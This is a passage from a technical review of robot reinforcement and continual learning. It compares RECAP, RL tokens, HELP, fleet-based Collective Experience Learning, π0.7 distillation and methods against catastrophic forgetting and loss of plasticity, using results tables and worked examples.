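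The company also let the robots run for long periods. According to the paper, one made espresso drinks for 13 hours, but in the announcement Amin and colleagues describe a run from 5:30am to 11:30pm, which would be 18 hours. Another robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home over more than two hours, and a third assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs show that the skills keep working beyond a short test. The company gives the duration of the espresso run but not the number of drinks or failures, so its failure rate can't be calculated.

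Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) repeated the main claims in *π*₀.₆*, a paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Conference reviewers check the method and the argument, but they don't normally rerun the robot experiments.

### Practising only the hardest part

RECAP needs hundreds of attempts to retrain the whole policy, which has billions of weights. Often the robot already does most of a task well and fails only in the last few millimetres. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a method for these cases, called RL tokens, that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a much smaller network alongside it.

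First, the developers add a component that compresses the large model's internal representation of the scene into a short summary, the RL token. A second component has to reconstruct the original representation from the token alone, which forces the token to keep as much information as possible. The developers then freeze all of this, so later training doesn't change it.

Two small networks learn during practice. One, the actor, receives the RL token and the movement that the large model proposes, and outputs an edited version of that movement. The other, the critic, predicts how well a movement will turn out, much like the Q-function in QT-Opt. Because the networks are small, a computer on the robot can update them hundreds of times a second, so the behaviour can change after each attempt, whereas RECAP updates only after the whole batch is complete.

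Training penalises the actor for deviating from the proposed movement, so it deviates only when the critic predicts a clear benefit. The actor could avoid the penalty by copying every proposal, but then it would never improve. To prevent this, the developers sometimes withhold the proposal, so the actor has to learn to produce a movement by itself. Operators can also step in, and the actor learns from their corrections.

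Physical Intelligence tested the method on four tasks:

- driving a tiny M3 screw with an electric screwdriver
- fastening a zip tie
- plugging in an Ethernet cable
- plugging in a power cord

The screwdriver has to line up with the screw to within a millimetre. Its tip is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a slight turn of the wrist moves the tip a long way. The company reports that practice made the most precise stages of the tasks up to three times as fast.

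The most detailed results are for the Ethernet cable:

| Who plugs in the cable | Median time steps |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | 228 |
| Person steering the robot | 146 |
| Large model with the trained actor | 66 |

If the robot takes 50 steps a second, as the espresso robot does, these medians are about 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 seconds. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations. Developers often claim that reinforcement learning lets a robot outperform the people who taught it, and this is direct evidence that it can, at least in speed on a short movement.

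Training took two hours, but only 15 minutes was robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, so a faster learning algorithm would barely have shortened the session. The result also covers only the insertion. The large model still has to find the cable, pick it up and bring it close to the socket, and small edits to its movements can't help much if it fails at those steps. The company also ran these tests itself. It reports throughput rather than separate success rates, so the gains combine speed with reliability.

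Because the large model stays frozen, practice with the Ethernet cable can neither damage nor improve its ability to fold laundry. The robot stores what it learned about cables only in the small actor.

### Staged learning at other laboratories

Two groups outside Physical Intelligence have since published systems that also learn first from demonstrations and then from the robot's own attempts, with human corrections along the way. These systems differ from RECAP mainly in how they treat the bad parts of an attempt.

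GigaBrain-0.7, a model GigaAI published in August 2026, learns from its own attempts in two stages (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In the offline stage, the robot collects successful and failed attempts, and training gives more weight to the segments with a higher advantage, in the style of AWR. In the online stage, the improved policy runs on the robot and learns from new attempts with the help of a critic, while an operator takes over in difficult situations. Ye and colleagues argue that without the offline stage, the robot would waste time repeating the same failures. FetchMan had a similar problem in simulation, where the weaker policy barely improved.

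GigaBrain-0.7 also uses a positive or negative label, which it first learns to follow during training on demonstrations. A separate model estimates how far the task has progressed, and the label is positive whenever progress increases:

label = 1 if progress later − progress now > 0, otherwise 0

Unlike RECAP's rule, GigaBrain-0.7's rule doesn't penalize the time a movement takes. If a second of movement raises the value from −600 to −580, its advantage under RECAP is −30, so it would normally count as bad. Under GigaBrain-0.7's rule, any movement that brings the task closer to completion counts as good. The label therefore distinguishes progress from stalling, but is less useful for distinguishing fast work from slow work.

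Ye and colleagues tested the effect of this label when the policy learns from demonstrations. Adding it raised success at gift wrapping from 0% to 60%, but success at sorting cubes only from 40% to 45%. All attempts at folding clothes succeeded with or without the label, but the average time fell from 107 to 79 seconds when it was added. They typically ran 10 to 20 attempts per setting, so the gain in cube sorting could easily be chance, while the gain in gift wrapping is less likely to be.

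This supports labelling actions by progress, but it doesn't test learning from the robot's own attempts. The comparison with other models on five complex tasks, where GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.9% and π0.5 76.6%, doesn't test it either, because all of those policies learned from demonstrations. Ye and colleagues leave the full description of their online method to a later report.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. A group at the Shanghai AI Laboratory further trained π0.5 on four laboratory tasks, with two operators supervising twelve robots. The robots had to put a beaker in a refrigerator, load a sample tray into a microplate reader, move four test tubes between racks, and drop a magnetic bar into a beaker, then put the beaker on a stirrer.

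HELP cuts each attempt into segments, which a model called VLAC-CUT classifies from the recording as progress, recovery from an error, idling, or actions that lead to failure. The policy is then trained to imitate only the progress and recovery segments, along with human corrections and the original demonstrations. Zhai and colleagues write that they found no sufficiently reliable way to use failures as negative examples when training by flow matching. RECAP's labels are meant to solve this problem, but the HELP experiments don't include a version with such labels, so they don't show which approach is better.

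They do include policies that learned from corrections without the robot's own segments. For each comparison, both versions started from the same policy and used the same number of human corrections:

| Task | Before practice | Corrections only | HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20%, 10 per hour | 60%, 33 per hour | 80%, 42 per hour |
| Microplate | 30%, 13 per hour | 60%, 25 per hour | 90%, 42 per hour |
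| Test tubes | 35%, 14 per hour | 70%, 28 per hour | 95%, 37 per hour |
| Stirrer | 55%, 66 per hour | 70%, 83 per hour | 90%, 112 per hour |

The stirrer task took one round and the other three tasks took two. In the second round, the corrections-only policy started from HELP's first-round policy, so its results already include some benefit from the robot's own attempts. HELP had the higher success rate in all seven comparisons across both rounds. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per test. That is too few to trust any single difference, but HELP would be unlikely to have the higher rate in all seven comparisons if the robot's own attempts added nothing.

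The experiment doesn't show that the cutting caused HELP's gains, because HELP trained on more data than the corrections-only version, and Zhai and colleagues didn't test a policy that learned from uncut attempts. On a separate set of recordings, VLAC-CUT scored 39% on a measure of how well it picks out moments when the task moves backwards, where 100% would be perfect. The best of the other models scored 22%. HELP therefore improved even though VLAC-CUT probably let some bad segments through.

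HELP's robots became more reliable but hardly faster. The average time for the test tubes was 93 seconds before practice and 93.4 seconds after it, and for the refrigerator it fell only from 72 to 67 seconds. After the first round, the robots were slower on both tasks because they had learned to recover from errors, which took time. RECAP's gains seem to have come largely from speed. The tasks and robots differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is what one would expect from the two designs. RECAP rates an action lower for being slower than usual, whereas HELP keeps any segment that makes progress, however long it takes.

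## Sharing experience across robots and tasks

What a robot learns from practice can accumulate in recordings of its attempts and in the weights of its policy. Nothing accumulates when a robot with fixed weights adjusts to a slippery floor and nobody uses the recording afterwards. Developers can use a recording to train any later network, but that network has to repeat the learning. Weights work immediately on any robot of the same kind, but further training can overwrite what they contain.

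### Where RECAP keeps its experience

RECAP accumulates data and discards weights. The data set for each task starts with demonstrations and grows with every round, but the policy restarts from the pre-trained network each time:

data after round k = data after round k − 1, plus the attempts by policy k − 1

policy k = pre-trained policy, trained further on the data after round k

The previous policy appears only in the first line, so it affects the next policy only through the attempts it made. The value function restarts in the same way. Amin and colleagues restart to avoid drift, though they write that continuing to train the latest policy may also give good results.

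The espresso specialist and the laundry specialist therefore start from the same pre-trained network, and each learns from its own data. Practice at one task can neither harm nor speed up learning on the other.

### Collective Experience Learning, step by step

Collective Experience Learning (CEL), a method from October 2026, does nearly the reverse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected as many as 96 two-armed robots to a single policy, which learns from their pooled successes while they work. All the robots in a run practise the same task. The group is from Tsinghua University and two companies, the robot maker AgiBot and Infinigence AI.

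The robots already have some skill when CEL begins. For each task, the developers first trained a vision-language-action model called π0 on human demonstrations. Operators then supervised robots across the fleet and took over when something went wrong, and the policy learned from those corrections. CEL uses no further demonstrations or corrections, though people still label each attempt and reset the scene.

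Each robot attempts the task at its own pace. If it succeeds, the whole recording goes into a shared buffer. If it fails, the training program uses a clip of the attempt to search the buffer for similar moments in successful attempts, but never imitates the failed attempt's actions. The clip lasts up to three seconds and ends a third of a second before the recording does, to leave out frames from after the failure.

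To compare two moments, the program describes each in numbers. A frozen copy of the policy's vision network turns the camera images into one list of numbers, and the robot's joint positions form another. The program scales both lists to the same magnitude, so neither dominates, and joins them. The distance d between two moments is the straight-line distance between their joined lists. Because the vision network is frozen, recordings from the morning and afternoon remain comparable.

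Two robots rarely do the same thing at exactly the same speed, so comparing frame 1 with frame 1 and frame 2 with frame 2 would miss many good matches. Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching one sequence to fit the other. Let D(i, j) be the smallest total distance for matching the failed clip up to frame i, with frame i matched to frame j of the successful run. Then

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smaller of D(i − 1, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 2)

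For the first frame of the clip, D equals d, so a match can begin anywhere in the successful run. After that, each step forward in the clip moves the match one or two frames forward in the run.

As an invented example, suppose each frame consists of one number, the distance in centimetres between a plug and its socket. The failed clip reads 6, 4, 2 and a successful run reads 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. The recurrence fills in this table row by row:

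| Failed clip ↓ / successful run → | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | – | – | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The best match ends at the smallest number in the bottom row, the 0 on the right. That 0 came from the 0 two columns back in the row above, which came from the 0 under 6. The successful robot made the same approach at half the speed. Under this rule, a successful run can take up to twice as long as the failed one and still match perfectly, but a faster run can't.

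The program typically selects the ten successful runs with the lowest average distance per frame. It takes the matching stretch from each and adds a second of movement before and after it. Training then samples those stretches more often. Each one-second chunk of recorded movement has a weight, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every search:

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + the share of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch

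A chunk's chance of being sampled is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. After one search, a new chunk has a weight of 1.44 if it lies wholly inside a retrieved stretch and 0.44 if the search passed over it, so a retrieved chunk is more than three times as likely to be sampled. If the search after every failure retrieved the same chunk, its weight would climb towards 8.3. Old weights fade, so training focuses on the robots' recent mistakes.

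The policy learns to imitate the sampled chunks, and the robots receive the new weights after every 500 updates. CEL uses no value function or advantage, and the reward only separates attempts the policy can imitate from those used for searching. RECAP trains on poor actions under a negative label and HELP discards them, whereas CEL uses failures to choose which successes the policy imitates.

### Why the search should help

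Yu and colleagues support this design with a simple model. Suppose a task has n stages, and stage k fails with probability φₖ when the robot reaches it. The chance of completing the task is

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₙ)

In the model, the benefit of imitating one more success at stage k is proportional to φₖ², where φₖ is the stage's failure rate. The rate is squared because overall success depends more on a stage that often fails, and because a successful example changes the policy more when success at that stage was less likely. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time is therefore 100 times as beneficial as one from a stage that fails 2% of the time.

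The proof covers only one small update, and it assumes that the stages are independent and that the search favours the ones that fail most. The second assumption is doubtful when an early mistake causes a late failure. If a robot grips a part badly and drops it a minute later, the clip shows the drop, so the search returns good examples of the later stage. RECAP's value function can trace such a failure back to the bad grip.

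### Results on five tasks

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times, 60 times on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. No one helped the robots during the trials.

| Task | Robots in training | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After CEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two roses and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
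| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screw a stool together | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone in its box | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Packing the phone takes two to three minutes. The robot has to put a manual, cable, charger, case and phone in the right places and then close the box. The rise in success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% is too large to be luck in the trials, since the 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method the researchers use, are about 71% to 86% and about 94% to 99.5%. The gain on the vase task is one extra success in 120 trials.

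These results also show that skills can transfer between robots. The two test robots performed well without having practised, even though robots of the same model differ in calibration and wear. However, they were the same model as the other robots and did the same tasks.

Most of the improvement came before CEL started. Averaged over the five tasks, human corrections raised success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the fleet's own practice under CEL then raised it to 97.3%. Those last 16 points are often the hardest to gain, but the fleet's practice probably couldn't have produced the first 45. After demonstrations alone, the robots packed the phone correctly in 2 of 120 trials, which would have left CEL with very few successes to copy.

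Six human operators who steered the robots through the same tasks did worse than CEL on average. They averaged 75% on phone packing, but individual scores ranged from 25% to 95%, so the policy's lead over the best operators is small.

### Fleet size

Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of the size of the fleet, so larger fleets also produced more data. For packing the phone, where every run began with the same 79.2% policy, the results were:

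| Robots in training | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after CEL | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. The same happened with two robots on the charger task, where success fell from 60% to 40%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect varied enough successes to cover all the ways the policy fails. Another possible reason is that the demonstrations and corrections never enter the buffer. What the policy learned from people is stored only in its weights, and training on a narrow set of its own successes could weaken it.

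The experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more data. The 96 robots worked about 660 robot-hours in total, which four robots could match in a week of continuous work. If those four reached 98%, the number of attempts would be what matters, but if they stalled, the variety of machines and workstations would matter too.

The earlier correction stage hints that variety matters. When operators corrected only one robot, the test robots' success rate at assembling the stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The researchers think the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With four robots, success rose to 80%, but larger fleets also had more data in that stage.

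### Comparison with RECAP and the ablations

Yu and colleagues also trained their own version of RECAP from the same starting policies. It averaged 85.8% over the five tasks, 11.5 points below CEL. On phone packing it scored 75.0%, slightly below the policy it started from.

This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the RECAP version had only one round of practice, its base model had not learned from advantage labels during pre-training, and it used a smaller value function for each task. It also had far less new experience. For phone packing, it learned from 458 new attempts and 978 recordings from the correction stage, while the 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts.

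A fleet of four working at the same rate would have made about 410 attempts, and CEL with four robots scored 50.8%. RECAP scored 75.0% with a similar amount of new data, which suggests that CEL's lead comes from the volume of experience rather than better use of each attempt. But RECAP also had the older recordings and some new human corrections, so even this comparison is rough. A third method, the RL tokens from Physical Intelligence, reached 85.0% on phone packing with one robot and about 40 complete attempts, though with frequent human corrections. CEL needed 16 robots to do as well without human corrections.

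The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of CEL at a time, all used 16 robots on phone packing:

| Version of CEL | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% |
| No search, so all successes are equally likely | 64.2% |
| Matched stretches without the extra second on each side | 57.5% |
| Old weights fade faster (0.80 instead of 0.88) | 70.8% |
| Old weights fade more slowly (0.95) | 82.5% |
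| Robots receive new weights every 100 updates | 75.0% |
| Robots receive new weights every 1,500 updates | 80.0% |

Without the search, the policy ended 15 points below where it started. Pooling successes and imitating them all equally was therefore worse than not practising, at least with a fleet of this size. A poorly tuned search was even worse than no search, because the matched stretches didn't help without the movements leading into and out of them.

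The method is also sensitive to its settings. A modest change in how fast the weights fade lowered performance by 16 points. The researchers report one result for each version, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

CEL stores experience mainly in the weights, which carry over from each update to the next throughout a run of seven or eight hours. The buffer drops its oldest recordings as new ones arrive. At the usual length of a phone-packing attempt, the buffer in each training process has room for about 100 successful attempts, or about 2,400 across the 24 processes that a fleet of 96 would use. But each of the five tasks has its own policy and its own runs, so nothing the fleet learned about folding shirts was used for packing phones.

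### One general model from many specialists

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence combined experience from different tasks in a general model with about 5 billion parameters, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The model learned from demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people, web material, and recordings of robots running earlier policies. Those recordings include the attempts that the RECAP specialists made during their reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues call this a kind of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what others can do.

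Such a mixture contains slow, clumsy and failed attempts, and a model that imitated all of it would learn an average of good and bad behaviour. The developers therefore add labels to the instruction that accompanies each recording:

- how long the attempt took, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps
- its quality on a scale from 1 to 5
- whether the robot is making a mistake in this segment

People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes. When π0.7 runs, the developers always request quality 5 and no mistakes, and they set the length so that only 15% of recorded attempts at that task were shorter. RECAP's positive label works similarly, but it comes from a value function that scores each moment of practice.

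Physical Intelligence reports in its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), that the single model matches the success rates of the RECAP specialists at doing laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, with the same or higher throughput. Ai and colleagues report that the model's throughput was higher on varied laundry and box assembly. They also compared it with specialists trained only by imitation, on tasks such as peeling vegetables, turning a shirt inside out and replacing a trash bag, and it performed nearly as well as all of them.

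Two ablations on the RECAP tasks test where this performance comes from. One version of the model was trained without recordings of robots running earlier policies, and another without the labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Both did worse than π0.7 on every task, and the gap was widest in throughput. Experience from practice therefore contributed to the general model. However, the first version lacked all such recordings, not only those of the specialists, so the test doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning added.

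A separate experiment shows why the labels matter as the dataset grows. The developers ranked human demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Performance kept improving with more data when the labels were included, even though the average quality fell, but adding the weaker demonstrations without labels could make the model worse. A company that wants to train on every recording therefore needs some way to mark which ones the model should imitate.

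Distillation may have lost some of the specialists' skill even though π0.7 matches them, because the model's memory of recent camera images and broader training set could have made up for the loss. The company also ran the tests itself. The result is still impressive in practice, because one set of weights now does what previously required several.

### Accumulated skill or repeated retraining

Whether this counts as cumulative learning depends largely on what one takes the learner to be.

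The learning can be considered cumulative if the stored recordings, the training procedure and the successive models are treated as one system. That system gained skill at the espresso, laundry and box tasks through practice in 2025, and in 2026 a single network had all three skills. Dividing π0.7's success rates by those of the specialists would give a retention ratio of about 1, as cumulative learning requires. New experience also joins one body of knowledge, which resembles the unification central to Thórisson and colleagues' definition. On this view, RECAP's restarts lose nothing important, because the recordings serve as the memory and training on old and new recordings together keeps the new from overwriting the old.

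The process can be called repeated retraining if the learner is the network that controls the robot. In RECAP, CEL and π0.7, no network mastered one task through practice and then went on to master another. The specialists practised, and π0.7, a different network, learned from their recordings. Engineers chose the tasks, decided which recordings to include, organised the quality scores and started each training run. Nearly all the learning across tasks happens in a separate training phase, which Thórisson and colleagues' ideal learner does not have.

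Retraining also takes more computation as skills accumulate. Suppose 100 skills each add the same amount of data, and engineers retrain on everything after each one. They would process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 skills' worth of data, compared with 100 if each skill needed training only once. Retraining after every 20 skills would reduce the total to 300. That may be practical for a company that releases a few models a year, but not for a household robot that should learn something new every day.

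The first case is convincing evidence of retention, because skills gained in practice reached a later model and still worked there. It is much weaker evidence of transfer, since none of these results shows that earlier practice reduces the practice a new task requires. A direct test would have π0.7 and a version trained without the specialists' recordings practise the same new task with RECAP, and count the attempts each needs to reach 90%. Ai and colleagues have already built a similar version for their ablation, and they name autonomous reinforcement learning from π0.7 as a future direction. If π0.7 needed clearly fewer attempts, its earlier practice would be making new skills easier to learn, even though engineers handle the retraining. If both needed the same number, the general model would be good at retaining skills but no better at learning new ones.

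## Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Retraining on every stored recording, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.7, protects old skills but takes more compute each time a skill is added. Training the existing network only on the new task takes less compute, but without some form of protection it usually ruins the old skills.

### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network's skills share the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to fit only the current data. An invented example with two weights shows the problem. Suppose this formula sets how hard a gripper squeezes:

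force = w₁ × (object is a cup) + w₂ × (object is heavy)

Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 if it is false. A force of 1 is a firm grip and 0 is the lightest one. The robot first learns to lift full mugs, which are heavy cups and need a force of 1. Both weights start at zero and training raises them equally, so each ends at 0.5.

Next, the robot learns to lift empty paper cups, which need a force of 0. Only w₁ affects the grip on a light cup, so training lowers w₁ to 0. The robot now grips paper cups with the right force, but it grips full mugs with a force of 0.5 and drops them.

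The network had enough capacity for both skills, since it would grip both objects correctly with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Training didn't reach these weights because the new data contained no mugs, so nothing increased w₂.

### Three measurements from one table

Suppose a robot learns tasks A, B and C in order, and after each one a tester measures its performance on every task learned so far. The last two rows of this invented table compare how quickly the robot and an untrained learner learned each task.

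| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after learning A | 90% | – | – |
| Success after learning B | 70% | 80% | – |
| Success after learning C | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Average success during training on the task | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| The same average for an untrained learner | 50% | 40% | 50% |

**Average final success** is the mean of the last test: (60 + 75 + 85) / 3 = 73.3%.

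**Forgetting** is the drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, averaged over the old tasks. If task A loses 30 points and task B loses 5, forgetting is 17.5 points. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to test a system called LifelongVLA.

**Forward transfer** measures how much earlier learning helps with a new task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning*, calculate it as

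(average during training − untrained learner's average) / (1 − untrained learner's average)

The division expresses the gain as a share of the possible improvement. This share is (0.52 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.2 for task B and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.4 for task C, so the average is 0.3. Task A is left out because it came first and had no earlier task to benefit from.

A low forgetting score can be misleading by itself, because a robot can get one without learning the tasks well. For example, a robot that reaches only 20% success on every task and stays there has a forgetting score of zero.

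### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, since a network can still perform its old tasks but be unable to learn a new one, or forget them all and still learn quickly.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two categories of image apart. The network kept its weights between tasks, apart from a new output layer. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, even though the tasks were about equally hard on average. They found a similar decline in reinforcement learning when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and kept changing the friction of the floor.

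This happens partly because some units in the network come to output zero for every input. Training can't revive such a unit because changing its weights slightly doesn't change its output, so the gradient is zero. The weights also tended to grow large, and the units became less varied.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful units. It estimates a unit's usefulness as

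running average of (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights)

A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's behaviour at first, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. Replacing units this way kept the network able to learn throughout the sequence. But the tests measured performance only on the current task, so they don't show that the method preserves old skills.

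Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) later compared resetting whole units with resetting individual weights, in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. Otherwise the two approaches did equally well. The models that control today's robots commonly use layer normalisation, so resetting whole units, the original remedy, may not be the best one for them. However, these experiments didn't involve robots.

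### Replaying old data

The most direct protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. Training the gripper on both mugs and paper cups would give w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

The LifelongVLA paper provides a clear test with a vision-language-action model, which learned ten simulated tasks in order by imitating demonstrations:

| Training method | Average final success | Forgetting (points) |
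|---|---|---|
| New data only | 7.8% | 85.3 |
| Plain replay | 70.2% | 21.8 |
| LifelongVLA | 83.2% | 12.7 |
| All ten tasks together | 89.6% | – |

(The paper reports lower forgetting, for example 11.4 points for LifelongVLA. Those averages include the tenth task, which the model had no chance to forget. The figures here cover the nine old tasks, as the paper's own formula requires.)

When trained only on new data, the model finished at 78% on the last task and 0% on the other nine. Plain replay prevented most of this forgetting, but one task, the fourth, still dropped from 62% to 0%, which shows that an average can hide the loss of a whole skill.

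LifelongVLA leaves the large model frozen and trains two low-rank adapters. A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B, so training has to adjust only those two. One of LifelongVLA's adapters learns quickly from the new task. The other changes slowly, and learns only from replayed examples and from the previous model's predictions on them. A small gate looks at the scene and instruction and sets α, the share of the slow adapter:

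weights in use = W + scale × [(1 − α) × fast adapter + α × slow adapter]

The system stores the model's compressed representation of an old scene instead of the images, which cuts storage from about 168 to 96 mebibytes per task. Success stayed comparable, according to He and colleagues, but with a single adapter it fell from 81.8% to 74.6%. Adding a second adapter raised it to 83.2% but doubled the number of trainable weights. The saving is also modest in practice, because even at 168 mebibytes per task, a thousand tasks would need only about 164 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

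The same group taught five tasks in order to a physical xArm robot, with 50 demonstrations of each. After the fifth task, the robot succeeded in more than 80% of 50 trials on every task, with only the instruction to identify the task. This is a good result for a real robot, but the threshold doesn't show how much the robot forgot, because a task that dropped from 98% to 81% would also pass. The simulated test used only one task order, and the researchers recommend testing several. LifelongVLA learns only by imitation, so these results don't show whether skills learned by trial and reward would be retained in the same way.

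### Replay in reinforcement learning

Replay is harder to use in reinforcement learning because the critic that judges the learner's actions can also forget. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robotic assembly. Like Physical Intelligence's RL-token method, it trains a small actor and critic alongside a large pre-trained model, but it carries them from one task to the next instead of starting with new ones.

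The critic trains only on the current task. For old tasks, the system keeps the last 20 to 100 attempts at each and trains the actor to keep producing the movements it produced before the new task began:

actor's loss = loss on the new task + λ × average of (new movement − previous movement)² on stored attempts

In the main simulated test, a robot learned to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut. The researchers averaged the results over four task orders, with four runs of each:

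| Method | Average success during training | Average final success | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 81.9% | 68.5% | 40.9 |
| Plain replay | 83.3% | 62.6% | 51.6 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 59.3% | 60.3% | 22.4 |
| ACCRUE | 82.3% | 91.7% | 6.8 |
| A saved copy of the networks for each task | 81.6% | 91.9% | – |

Plain replay, which used the critic to improve the actor on old tasks as well as new ones, led to more forgetting than no replay. Kim and colleagues argue that a few stored attempts aren't enough to keep the critic accurate on old tasks, so it pushes the actor in wrong directions. On a second set of simulated tasks, in which the robot inserted five differently shaped plugs in turn, forgetting was 17.5 points without replay, 17.6 with plain replay and 5.4 with ACCRUE.

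Forgetting also depended on the number of stored attempts. In one task order, it fell from 19.2 points with 10 attempts per task to 6.2 with 100, then rose slightly to 8.3 with 200.

Earlier learning also helped with later tasks. ACCRUE averaged 82.3% during training, compared with 74.1% for networks that started afresh on every task, which is a forward transfer of about 0.3 by the formula above. The inherited networks therefore showed no sign of lost plasticity, though three tasks are far too few to rule it out.

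ACCRUE then learned two sequences of assembly tasks on a physical robot arm, one with three tasks and one with five. Training on each task ended when the robot succeeded in 19 of its last 20 attempts. On the later tasks, inheriting the networks cut the practice time needed to reach that level by 31.0% to 68.5%. After each new task, the robot was retested on every earlier one. It succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials in each of the 13 retests, and in 252 of 260 trials (97%) overall.

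These results come closer to cumulative reinforcement learning than those of any robot system in the earlier sections. One pair of networks learned several tasks by trial and reward, kept the old skills and learned later ones faster. However, the tasks were closely related, since nearly all involved fitting one part into or onto another. People also provided 5 or 10 demonstrations per task and judged the attempts.

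The researchers also had to keep the large model from forgetting old skills, so before each new task they retrained it on all demonstrations so far. ACCRUE therefore still depends on a growing archive of demonstrations. When they kept only 5% of the old demonstrations in one simulated sequence of tasks, average final success fell from 96.1% to 89.4%.

The table also shows that saving a separate copy of the small networks after each task works about as well as ACCRUE. Both methods require information about which task the robot faces. Separate copies take more storage, but the difference may be minor for networks this small.

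### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method that needs no old data. After each task it estimates how strongly the network's behaviour on that task depends on each weight. It then trains on the next task with a penalty for changing important weights:

loss = loss on new task + λ × sum over weights of importance × (weight − old weight)²

In the gripper example, the two weights are equally important for mugs. With a penalty as strong as the new task's loss, training would stop at w₁ = 0.25 and leave w₂ at 0.5. The robot would grip mugs with a force of 0.75 instead of 1, and paper cups with 0.25 instead of 0. It would remember mugs better than without the penalty, but learn paper cups worse. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how raising w₂ could make up for lowering w₁.

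The assembly experiments had a similar result. In the three-task test, EWC roughly halved forgetting, but average success during training fell from 81.9% to 59.3%. EWC also had lower final success than the method with no protection.

EWC did even worse in a test by He and colleagues, who developed Continual Policy Consolidation (CPC). They trained a separate "teacher" policy for each task by reinforcement learning, then trained a single "student" to imitate the teachers one after another. After ten tasks, the student averaged 12.3% with no protection and 16.8% with EWC. Separate networks, one per task, averaged 93.4%. A weight penalty adds little overhead and is useful when keeping the old data isn't allowed, but these results suggest it isn't enough by itself for a sequence of varied robot tasks.

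### Adding separate modules

A developer can also give each task its own weights. In the gripper example, the robot would freeze the two weights for mugs and add two more for paper cups. It couldn't forget either skill, but it would need a way to select the right pair for each task.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) builds on progressive neural networks. Each new task adds a network called a column, and older columns stay frozen. Connections from the old columns let the new one reuse their internal signals. Each connection has a gate with a value between 0 and 1, which training lowers if the old skill doesn't help.

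Freezing the columns guarantees that the robot keeps its old skills, provided it chooses the right column. A language model chooses from short descriptions of the skills, and signals that a new column is needed if no existing one works. Across twelve simulated tasks, each new column after the first learned its task faster than a network trained on that task alone, so the old skills also helped the robot learn new ones.

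The drawback is that the number of connections grows faster than the number of tasks. If every column connects to all earlier ones, n tasks require n(n − 1) / 2 connected pairs, which is 66 for 12 tasks and 499,500 for 1,000. The columns in this system are 400 units wide, so an ordinary connection between two layers has 400 × 400 = 160,000 weights. A low-rank connection of rank r has 2 × r × 400 weights, so rank 8 needs only 6,400, or 25 times fewer. Even then, 1,000 tasks would need about 3.2 billion weights to connect a single layer.

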